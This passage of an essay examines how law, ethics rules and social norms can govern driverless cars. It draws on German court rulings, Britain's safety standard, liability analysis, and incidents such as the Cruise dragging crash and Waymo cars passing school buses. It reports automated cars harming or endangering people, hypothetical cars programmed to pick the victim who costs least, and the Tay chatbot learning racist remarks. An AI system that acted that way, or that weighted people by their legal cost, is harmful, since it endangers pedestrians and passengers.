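German lawyers approach the same question through the constitution. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and eventually landed and surrendered. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act in 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

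The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the section void, partly because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose. The Court also held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their dignity, because the state may not turn a person into "a mere object of the state". This applied even if the passengers would probably have died soon anyway, since dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. The Court had no objection based on life or dignity to shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers.

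The judgment is about what the state may do to people it can identify. It is unclear how much of it applies to software that engineers write years before anyone knows who will be in the road.

### Rules 7 to 9 of the Ethics Commission

In Rule 5, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving called for preventing dilemmas, and in Rules 7 to 9 it dealt with those that remain.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. In the case of the boy and the ball, the car would have to ram the parked car if nobody were in it. D'Amato and colleagues are less clear about this, because one of their requirements is that the car keep clear of objects as well as people. The Commission had doubts even about Rule 7, since damage to property can also hurt people. A crash might cause an oil spill from a road tanker, for example, or cut off a city's electricity. The Commission adopted the rule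 anyway because it is workable and should reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one life and another. The Commission thinks nobody can program these choices in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because they depend too much on the particular situation. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide that the driver was not culpable. The court makes that judgement afterwards, with all the circumstances in view, and the Commission argues that engineers can't easily turn it into a general rule.

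Rule 9 has four parts:

- The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile. The Commission defends the third by comparing it to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. Likewise, programming that lowered every road user's risk equally would have been in the interest of even the people it ended up killing. Yet the Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It then suggests that the answer may be different if all of them are already in danger, and admits that its members could not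 agree.

One of those members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, discusses a simpler case in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A child appears in front of a car on a narrow road between a cliff face and a sharp drop, and the car can't stop in time. Lütge says that programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so all the car can do is brake as well as possible. He accepts programming that reduces casualties in general, but says it should also account for the severity of injuries, so that a car doesn't kill one person to avoid grazing several.

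### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 Germany wrote some of these rules into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, translates the relevant part. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- "is designed to avoid and reduce harm"
- takes account of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority"
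- uses no "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when harm to human life is unavoidable.

A decree of 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", which forbids a driverless car to put its occupants' protection above that of people outside it. The name refers to a Mercedes executive who implied in 2016 that the company's driverless cars would save their occupants even if that meant killing pedestrians. After an outcry, the company said that he had been misquoted. The European Union adopted very similar rules in August 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles.

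The Commission's ban on offsetting victims is missing from both the act and the decree. So is any duty to save the larger number.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Britain, by contrast, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, under which driverless cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that courts already judge human drivers by this standard.

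CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government proposed ten safety principles in a consultation that ran until 9 September 2026. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists their five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The principles will be used to help decide which cars may use public roads, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

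None of these themes is about choosing between victims, and the standard offers little help with that choice. A careful and competent driver mostly avoids situations that require it. If she does face one, she has a fraction of a second and acts on instinct, and a court would forgive a wide range of reactions. An engineer has months to decide and would have to choose which of those reactions to copy.

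United Nations rules are also mainly about avoiding crashes. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes in countries that apply it. It requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which is close to Principle 0. *Automated Vehicles*, the British Department for Transport's full consultation paper, also discusses a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems.

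### Cars that minimise liability

Regulators can forbid some choices, but within those limits a company decides how its cars behave. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) predicts that companies that maximise profit will build cars to behave in whatever way costs the company least in court. The idea comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested in 1897 that the way to understand law is to look at it as a bad man would, who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison.

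In Casey's main example, five teenagers are playing a ball game on the pavement. The ball bounces into the road, and all five run after it from behind parked cars, into the path of a driverless car with one passenger. The car can't stop, so it must either hit the teenagers or swerve so sharply that it overturns. Either choice will probably cause serious injury or death.

Suppose each victim would be owed $5 million (an invented figure). Under *strict liability*, the company pays for any harm its car causes, whoever was at fault. Hitting the teenagers costs $25 million and overturning costs $5 million, so the car swerves. Under *contributory negligence*, victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident get nothing. Hitting the teenagers now costs nothing and overturning still costs $5 million, so the car does not swerve, even though, as Casey points out, the two cases are morally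 identical.

Most American states now use a rule between these two, *comparative negligence*, which reduces a victim's damages according to the victim's share of the blame. If the teenagers' share is f and each victim's damages would be D, the company compares

5D(1 − f) with D

and the car swerves if f is less than 80%. Many states also refuse damages to victims who are mostly to blame, which lowers the threshold to about half. The car would have to guess in an instant what percentage a jury would later settle on.

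Damages also vary from person to person. They usually include lost earnings, so a car that minimised liability would protect a young surgeon more carefully than a retired cleaner. German law prohibits weighting people by age or other personal characteristics, but Casey's bad man would do so wherever it was legal.

Casey admits that the example is simplified, and mentions insurance, bad publicity and uncertainty about how courts will rule. Publicity may matter more than he suggests. Mercedes backed away from its executive's remark within days, although no court had ruled on it. Crashes with a choice of victims are so rare that a company would save very little by choosing the victim who would cost it least, and it could lose a great deal if the public found out. Many companies will probably prefer a car that just brakes, because that is easy to defend.

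### The same crash under different rules

The table compares how a car would treat Casey's teenagers under each set of rules. The last column changes the example so that swerving would kill one pedestrian on the pavement instead of endangering the passenger.

| Rules | Swerving endangers the passenger | Swerving kills a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost under strict liability | Swerves | Swerves |
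| Lowest cost under contributory negligence | Does not swerve | Does not swerve |
| D'Amato and colleagues | Does not swerve | Does not swerve |
| Ethics Commission | No clear answer | Does not swerve |
| Section 1e and the 2022 decree | No clear answer | No clear answer |

D'Amato and colleagues say little about passengers in their principles. Their car stays upright because an evasive manoeuvre must end in a safe state, which rules out ending up on its roof. This requirement seems to exist mainly because the software plans only about ten seconds ahead and might otherwise steer into a second crash it hasn't yet predicted, but in this case the requirement also settles a choice between one life and five.

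The Ethics Commission discusses a car that must either drive off a hillside road or hit several children. It objects to the state imposing an answer and holds that nobody has to sacrifice their own life for others, but also that people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice people who don't. It is unclear whether teenagers who run into the road count as taking part in traffic. Lütge thinks the car should brake and stay on the road.

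Section 1e requires the car to reduce harm, which seems to favour swerving in both cases. The decree prevents the car from putting its passenger first but doesn't require it to put the passenger last. Most German legal scholars think the constitution forbids sacrificing the pedestrian to save five others, but the act doesn't address the question.

### Judging a driver and programming a car

Kirchmair first objects that the German debate borrows from criminal law, which deals with a different question. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and can only choose whom to kill, and in 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon away from a crowded train and towards three workmen. Neither jurist would have blamed the man for his choice. But they were asking whether a court should punish someone afterwards for what he did in an emergency. Excusing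 the official doesn't imply that a legislature should order every railway to do the same, or forbid it to.

Kirchmair argues that the hijacked plane is also a poor model, because shooting it down would almost certainly kill particular people, whereas a car compares the chances of hitting and hurting people it has no information about. In another hostage case, Russian forces pumped potentially lethal gas into a Moscow theatre where terrorists were holding the audience. The European Court of Human Rights accepted its use, mainly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, which isn't true of a car that swerves towards a bystander.

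His second objection is that the act doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a car must hit either a larger or a smaller group, so the manufacturer can still choose. Every option needs a justification, including doing nothing. With five people ahead and one to the side, staying on course kills five, swerving kills one, and the coin toss that Etzioni and Etzioni recommend kills three on average. Kirchmair thinks that European human rights law neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group, and that a legislature has to decide.

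He also sees a good argument for saving the larger group. If all six people had to choose a rule before knowing where they would be standing, they would presumably all choose swerving, because each would have a one in six chance of dying if the car swerved and a five in six chance if it stayed on course. This argument works only if everyone is equally likely to be in each position. A postal worker who walks alone every day will be alone on the pavement more often than people who go about in groups, so the rule would shift risk onto her. The Commission's condition that programming must reduce everybody's risk equally is therefore harder to meet than it looks.

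Kirchmair also disagrees with D'Amato and colleagues about American law. Kirchmair finds no rule on these dilemmas in federal or state law. Arizona's law on driverless cars, for example, requires that if a car's driving system fails, the car must reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but it has no rule for choosing between victims. D'Amato and colleagues derive their answer from the general duty of care. But they call their reading of that duty strict, and the rulings they cite are about people who were driving, not engineers who planned a collision in advance. Their answer is a reasonable proposal for how the law should be read, but a court could reject it.

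### Moving the judgement to lawmakers

If the law fixes the answer in advance, the car doesn't have to make a moral judgement, but somebody still does. D'Amato and colleagues decided that the number of victims doesn't count, and the German parliament decided that a person's age doesn't. Casey's cars would take their morality from judges who weren't deciding how a machine should steer. Contributory negligence goes back to an English case of 1809, in which the judges had to decide whether a man who rode his horse into a pole lying across the road could claim damages.

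There are still good reasons to let lawmakers decide. They have months to think, can hear from people who would bear the risk, answer to voters and decide in public. A committee report of the Bundestag, the German parliament, records that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats backed the 2021 act. Casey reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If cars will do whatever the law makes cheapest, then citizens, who can change the law, determine the machines' morality more than engineers do.

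A published rule also lets people object before it harms anyone. The six people who challenged the Aviation Security Act were frequent flyers who had never been on a hijacked plane, and the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that they shouldn't have to wait until they became victims. A pedestrian can't challenge a setting in a company's software in this way if she doesn't know it exists.

The Ethics Commission worried that people would lose the freedom to make such decisions themselves. A driver on the hillside road may choose to risk his own life for the children, but he no longer has that choice once lawmakers or programmers have made it for him. This is a real loss for a driver who would have had time to choose. Most drivers in a crash don't have time, and a robotaxi passenger can't steer anyway.

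In practice, lawmakers can avoid the decision too. The German parliament settled the questions most people agree on, such as whether a person matters more than a parked car, and left the choice between one life and five to manufacturers. Rule 8 suggests a public agency to investigate driverless-car accidents and collect the lessons. Parliament could at least learn from the agency's records what manufacturers had chosen in its place.

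## When rules conflict, run out or give the wrong result

Lawmakers can't foresee every case their rules will apply to. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart later called this uncertainty at the edges of general rules their *open texture*. It arises partly because lawmakers can't know what cases will come up, and partly because they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car.

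Hart thought that most cases are clear and that judges need discretion only for the rest. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even a clear word can mislead. If local people want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, the truck is a vehicle, but a rule against vehicles in the park is hardly meant to keep it out. An ambulance is also a vehicle, and a park keeper would let it in without checking the rules. A robotaxi whose map marks the park as closed will stay out even if its passenger has seen somebody collapse by the pond.

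### Stop at red, or drive with reasonable care

Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, such as "stop at red", from a *standard*, such as "drive with reasonable care". A legislature that writes a rule makes most of the decision beforehand, whereas one that writes a standard leaves most of it to the driver, and then to the police officer and the court that later review the driver's conduct.

In the late 1990s, Montana's highways had a standard instead of a numerical daytime speed limit. Drivers had to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down as too vague, and the legislature brought back numerical limits.

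An engineer programming a car to follow Montana's old law would have had to supply the number that the officer could not. D'Amato and colleagues accept that words like "due care" and "prudent" need human judgement before software can use them, and they want courts to judge these programming decisions as they would a human driver's. They also summarise a 2017 article by Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, who suggested that industry standards could help to define what is reasonable for an automated car. The companies that sell the cars would then help to define their own legal duties. A legal standard such as "due care" therefore leaves the moral judgement to whoever applies it, which may be an engineer, an industry committee or, if neither has decided, the car.

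### The branch and the double yellow line

Rules can also conflict. A ban on crossing a double yellow line, for example, can conflict with the duty to drive with care for other people. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a small branch poking out into a road with such a line down the middle. A human driver would drift over the line and back. A car that strictly obeys the ban might stop dead, and the human drivers behind might crash into it.

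Many American traffic codes deal with this by letting drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues would let their car do so too. But such exceptions tend to reintroduce a standard. Goodall points out that Virginia's law permits the movement "provided such movement can be made safely", which seems to make it legal as long as the car doesn't crash. The car has to decide before it knows whether it will crash, and it can determine from its sensors that the other lane is clear only with a confidence of, say, 98% or 99.99%.

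How sure it should be depends on what is in front of it. Suppose a head-on crash would do 200 units of harm, on a scale where one death is 100, and staying in the lane would do S units. If the only aim is to minimise expected harm, the car should cross when the probability p that the other lane is clear satisfies

p > 1 − S/200

The values of S below are invented.

| What is ahead | Expected harm of staying in the lane (S) | Confidence needed to cross |
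|---|---|---|
| A fallen pedestrian | 80 | 60% |
| A branch, with another car close behind | 0.1 | 99.95% |
| A plastic bag | 0.001 | 99.9995% |

If the car estimates a 98% probability that the lane is clear, it would cross the line for the pedestrian but not for the branch. At 99.99%, it would cross for both, but not for the bag. The decision also depends on how reliably the car identifies the object. If it estimates a 90% probability that the object is a bag and a 10% probability that it is a person, S is about 8, and the car should cross once the probability that the lane is clear reaches 96%.

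The 60% figure is hard to accept because it would allow a manoeuvre with a 40% chance of a head-on crash into somebody who has done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks endangering a new person is worse than failing to save the one already in danger will demand far more confidence that the manoeuvre is safe. The ban on crossing the line had seemed to spare people from deciding how much confidence to require. They do have to decide, though they can do so in advance.

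Chris Gerdes of Stanford appears on both sides of the question of how strictly automated cars should follow traffic laws. Goodall cites him and Sarah Thornton, also of Stanford, as arguing against programming these laws as hard limits, because human drivers weigh obeying most of them against saving time. Gerdes later joined D'Amato and colleagues, whose car obeys every explicit traffic rule outside emergencies. By 2016, Google had acknowledged that it let its cars exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic when driving more slowly would be dangerous.

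### A duck, and two men in the road

Sometimes no specific rule applies. In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson, then head of Google's driverless-car project, shows one of the cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on an ordinary street. He remarks that the state's driving handbook doesn't cover this. The car slowed down and drove on safely. Nobody had foreseen this situation, but a general instruction to be careful around people was enough, because caution left nobody worse off.

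In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, whom KQED identifies as Amina V. PCMag's *Men Stall Waymo Driverless Car to Catcall Female Passenger Inside* (2024) explains that the cars are designed to stop for pedestrians, so this one stayed where it was although the light was green. California forbids pedestrians to hold up traffic unnecessarily in a crosswalk, but that rule doesn't cover what a driver should do for a frightened passenger when pedestrians break it.

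A human driver could have sounded the horn, reversed, or crept forward until the men backed away. Creeping forward might have injured one of them, and waiting left the passenger trapped, so the situation was morally fraught even though it unfolded slowly. Waymo could write a rule for such cases, but it would be hard to draft. If the cars always wait, anyone can trap a passenger by standing in the road. If they edge forward after half a minute, they will sooner or later edge towards someone who is confused, deaf or having a seizure. Telling those people apart from the two men requires understanding what people are doing and why, which is close to what moral judgement would require.

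### The Cruise crash

The worst of these failures came from a safety routine. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

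| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The car is accelerating towards it at 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the next lane. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver, who later flees, hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
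| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| +1.78 | The car stops. |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The routine that moved the car was meant to bring it to what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, usually by pulling over, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor collision may cause another one or block an ambulance. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise for cars that had blocked San Francisco's streets encouraged the company to make them move off quickly. This car wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull over, as programmed. It did not register that a person was beneath it, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped only because her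 body made a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. That driver would only have needed to realise that what was under the car might be a person. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

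The rule was more at fault than the sensors, because it took no account of uncertainty. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should know where every vulnerable person nearby is before it moves, and should wait briefly for a remote assistant. An engineer could have written that instruction in 2022, and it requires no moral reasoning from the car. A car that did reason about ethics might well have pulled over too if it believed it had been bumped from the side.

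Cruise said in its public statement on the findings that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman, but Exponent's analysis found that the car would not have touched her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. Koopman adds that the car may have broken California's traffic law before anybody was hurt, by speeding up while she was crossing in front of it. Its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was out of the way until the Nissan hit her.

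### School buses in Austin

Waymo's trouble with school buses was a different sort of failure, because the law was clear and sound but the cars in effect put a rule of courtesy ahead of it. To protect children, drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains why some of the company's cars stopped and then drove on. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it and moved off to let it through.

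The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating them on 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In a letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the city's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written to reassure the district. In one, according to Claims Journal, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

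The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined and said its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the count of illegal passes had reached 24 by mid-January.

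Leaving a decision to a human can make the result worse, as it did in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus during that stop.

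Human drivers seem to learn from a ticket. An assistant police chief quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* said that about 98% of those cited that term had not received a second citation. Comparing that figure with Waymo's record is unfair to the company, because its fleet must meet many more school buses in a term than one motorist does. But when the cars in a fleet share a flaw, citing one of them doesn't change how any of them drive until engineers find the cause.

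They may not have found all of it. When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it noted that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

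### What is legal and what is right

A machine that follows the law perfectly may still do wrong, because the legal action is not always the right one. Lin mentions speeding in an emergency, which is illegal but may be right. He also imagines a car that will not drive itself in daylight because a headlight is broken. The car would be obeying the law, but it would be doing the wrong thing if its owner needed to get to a hospital.

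Hart's article with the park example also discusses a German woman who reported her husband in 1944 for insulting Hitler because she wanted to be rid of him. Such insults were a crime under Nazi statutes, and a court sentenced him to death, though he was apparently sent to the front instead. Hart thought it clearer to admit that such statutes were law and to ask separately whether anyone should obey them. A system built only to comply with the law would not consider the second question.

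Machines' lack of discretion matters most when they enforce the law. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, the bus driver James Blake had Rosa Parks arrested because she would not give up her seat to a white passenger. Another driver might have let her stay seated. A driverless bus programmed to apply the city's segregation code would have reported every such passenger on every route. Yet few people would want a bus company's software to decide which laws to obey, since it might as easily ignore a good one. It seems safer to let people like Parks disobey bad laws and let courts and legislatures overturn them, provided that machines don't enforce the law so thoroughly that nobody can disobey it.

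The gap between law and ethics may be much smaller on the road. According to D'Amato and colleagues, Prakken argues that traffic law and ethics embody the same values of safety and efficiency, so they require almost exactly the same things of a car. Where the traffic code seems to demand something wrong, other law often corrects it. For example, courts have accepted running a red light to get an injured person to hospital. Lin thinks that programming a car to "slavishly follow the law" could be foolish and dangerous.

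Lin and Prakken disagree less than it seems, because Lin is mostly discussing the traffic code and Prakken the whole legal system, including the necessity defence. Law matches ethics better when it is defined more broadly, partly because the broader law uses words like "reasonable" and "necessary", which require judgement. Engineers can program precise rules that are sometimes wrong, but they can't simply program the flexible law that is usually right.

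Safety and efficiency also leave out fairness. A car could keep a smaller distance from pedestrians in poor districts and still be legal, efficient and safe on average, but many people would call this wrong.

### Revising the rules after each failure

Defenders of law and custom can accept all these cases and reply that people revise rules that fail, as lawmakers and courts have long done with traffic law. Software makes revision faster. Waymo decided on its school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and had installed it in every affected car 18 days later. No legislature can retrain every driver in a state that quickly.

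Revision still comes too late for whoever suffers the first failure, and one failure may not be enough to prompt it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after multiple reports of its cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports. The number of failures before a working fix is roughly

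N = k + r × t

where k is the number it takes for someone to notice the pattern, r is the number per week after that, and t is the number of weeks until the fix works. At the rate of 1.5 violations a week that Austin's schools calculated, a fix that takes six weeks allows nine more. A fleet five times as large would allow 45 more, although it would also reveal the pattern sooner. This is tolerable if most failures resemble those in Austin, where no child was hurt and each violation still gave a warning. It is much less so when the first failure leaves a woman pinned under a car.

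The formula also assumes that the fix works. Most of the school-bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after Waymo's fix, so t may have been months rather than weeks. Revisions can also cause harm. The school-bus failures themselves began with an earlier update. If every company now makes its cars wait for a human after a collision, more cars will block ambulances, and the human may wrongly answer "No".

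People can't revise a rule if they don't know how it failed. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The report found no proof of an intent to mislead. The DMV, which says it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

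Human rules have failed and been revised in the same way. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who can't see whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. John Pokora, a truck driver in Illinois, didn't get out at a crossing where parked boxcars blocked his view, and a train hit him. The lower courts rejected his claim because of the rule. In 1934 the Supreme Court reversed them, partly because a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to the truck. It left juries to decide what a careful driver would have done, rather than writing a better rule. This was a good revision for human drivers, but it would have given a programmer no rule to implement.

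## Social norms and customs as constraints

Careful drivers do many things that no statute or court requires, such as letting another car in where two lanes merge. Unwritten rules like this could settle many small conflicts in ordinary driving that lawmakers have never considered.

### What makes a rule a social norm

Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, gives an exact definition. It covers situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from cooperating. A rule for such situations is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

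- They believe that enough other people follow it.
- They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.

Some people need the threat of punishment to follow a social norm, while others follow it because they know it is expected of them. Both groups prefer to follow the norm only if other people do too. A driver who lets others merge would stop if she found that nobody else did it.

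| Kind of rule | Example on the road | Why a driver keeps to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Adjusting the mirrors before setting off | It is useful whatever other people do |
| Convention | Driving on the right | Everyone wants to be on the same side as everyone else |
| Law | Stopping at a red light | The state made the rule, and police and courts enforce it |
| Moral rule | Not running somebody over in anger | It would be wrong even if everyone did it |
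| Social norm | Letting one car merge ahead | Other drivers do it and expect it, though refusing would save a few seconds |

One rule can belong in several rows. Driving on the right is also a law, but few drivers would switch sides if the legislature repealed it.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, to explain how a norm changes people's preferences. Suppose two drivers often meet at a merge. If both let the other in when needed, each scores 3, and if neither does, each scores 1. If only one does, the driver who refuses scores 4 and the other scores 0. Refusing scores higher whatever the other driver does, so both refuse and score 1. Drivers who follow a norm of taking turns would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates than take advantage of them, so each does best by doing what the other does. In experiments that Bicchieri describes, however,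 cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players stop cooperating.

A driverless car doesn't fit this definition well, because it has no wish to meet anyone's expectations and feels no embarrassment when other drivers honk. When engineers program it to let one car in, they turn the norm into a design rule, which the car follows whether or not other drivers do the same. Disapproval can still influence the company, but only through complaints, bad publicity and lost customers.

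### Waymo's more assertive cars

Engineers can make a machine follow existing customs, or people can change their customs to suit the machine. Google took the first approach when it let its cars exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic, and Waymo has recently gone further.

Polite driving had drawbacks. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that robotaxis kept letting others go first. Other drivers cut in front of them, and the cars then braked hard. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had begun to roll forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian had quite finished crossing. Most human drivers do the same, although it is technically illegal.

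In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, who says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He calls this necessary for running a large service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gives the example of a delivery truck blocking a street with a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now drive round the truck, as people do.

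Custom is useful here because it resolves the conflict between staying behind the line and not obstructing traffic. The rolling start at the crosswalk is harder to defend, since no rule requires a driver to set off early. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Starting early saves the passenger and the drivers behind a second or two, but it startles the pedestrian and puts them at slightly more risk.

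People may also allow each other liberties that they would not allow a machine. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, and she doesn't want to wait behind one that does so on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling through is safe. Drossler's neighbours may accept her rolling stops because they could blame her if she misjudged one, and copying the custom into a car would remove that safeguard.

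### The theory of appropriateness

A machine has to know a custom before it can follow it. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain how people follow customs without consulting a moral theory. In their model, people decide what to do largely by completing patterns. Given a situation and a person's memories, the brain produces a likely continuation, much as a language model continues a text. Someone who walks into a funeral, for example, lowers her voice without first reasoning about respect.

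Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that people in a large group customarily encourage by showing approval of it or disapproval of the alternative. Unlike Bicchieri's definition, this one doesn't refer to individuals' beliefs or preferences, so it is easier to apply to a machine. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can recognise a breach of an implicit norm but can't state the norm as a single rule, so an engineer can't program it by hand.

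Language models have made it easier to specify common sense to a machine. In 2016 AI safety researchers discussed a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones that somebody had put down. They expected engineers to struggle to capture this distinction in the numerical reward that the robot would maximise. A language model has already learned that people want their phones back, and Leibo and colleagues write that its user can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

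They also reject the idea that a society needs shared goals. In their view, people live together despite deep disagreements because norms and institutions help prevent and settle conflicts. A later paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing* (2025), develops this with an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. It compares researchers who look for one true set of values to astronomers, and recommends that they work like tailors, stitching a quilt out of people's conflicting norms and interests. A care robot could then follow the customs of one nursing home while a robot in the next town followed different ones.

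If the theory is right, a machine could behave acceptably in most situations without weighing moral considerations. The psychologist Bertram Malle also wants robots to learn the norms of their community, but in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) he calls the result a moral machine. He writes that people may know more norms than words, and that they know when one norm overrides another. For example, a carer who always knocks before entering a resident's room will walk straight in if she hears him fall. A robot that does the same has put his safety ahead of his privacy. If it worked out the exception for itself, it has done something very close to machine moral judgement, even if it did so by completing a pattern.

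### Customs that a machine should not copy

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also keep bad behaviour going. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make the more basic objection that facts about what people do can't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and was soon repeating racist remarks. They would have machines learn facts from observation, including facts about what people value, but take ethical principles from moral philosophy.

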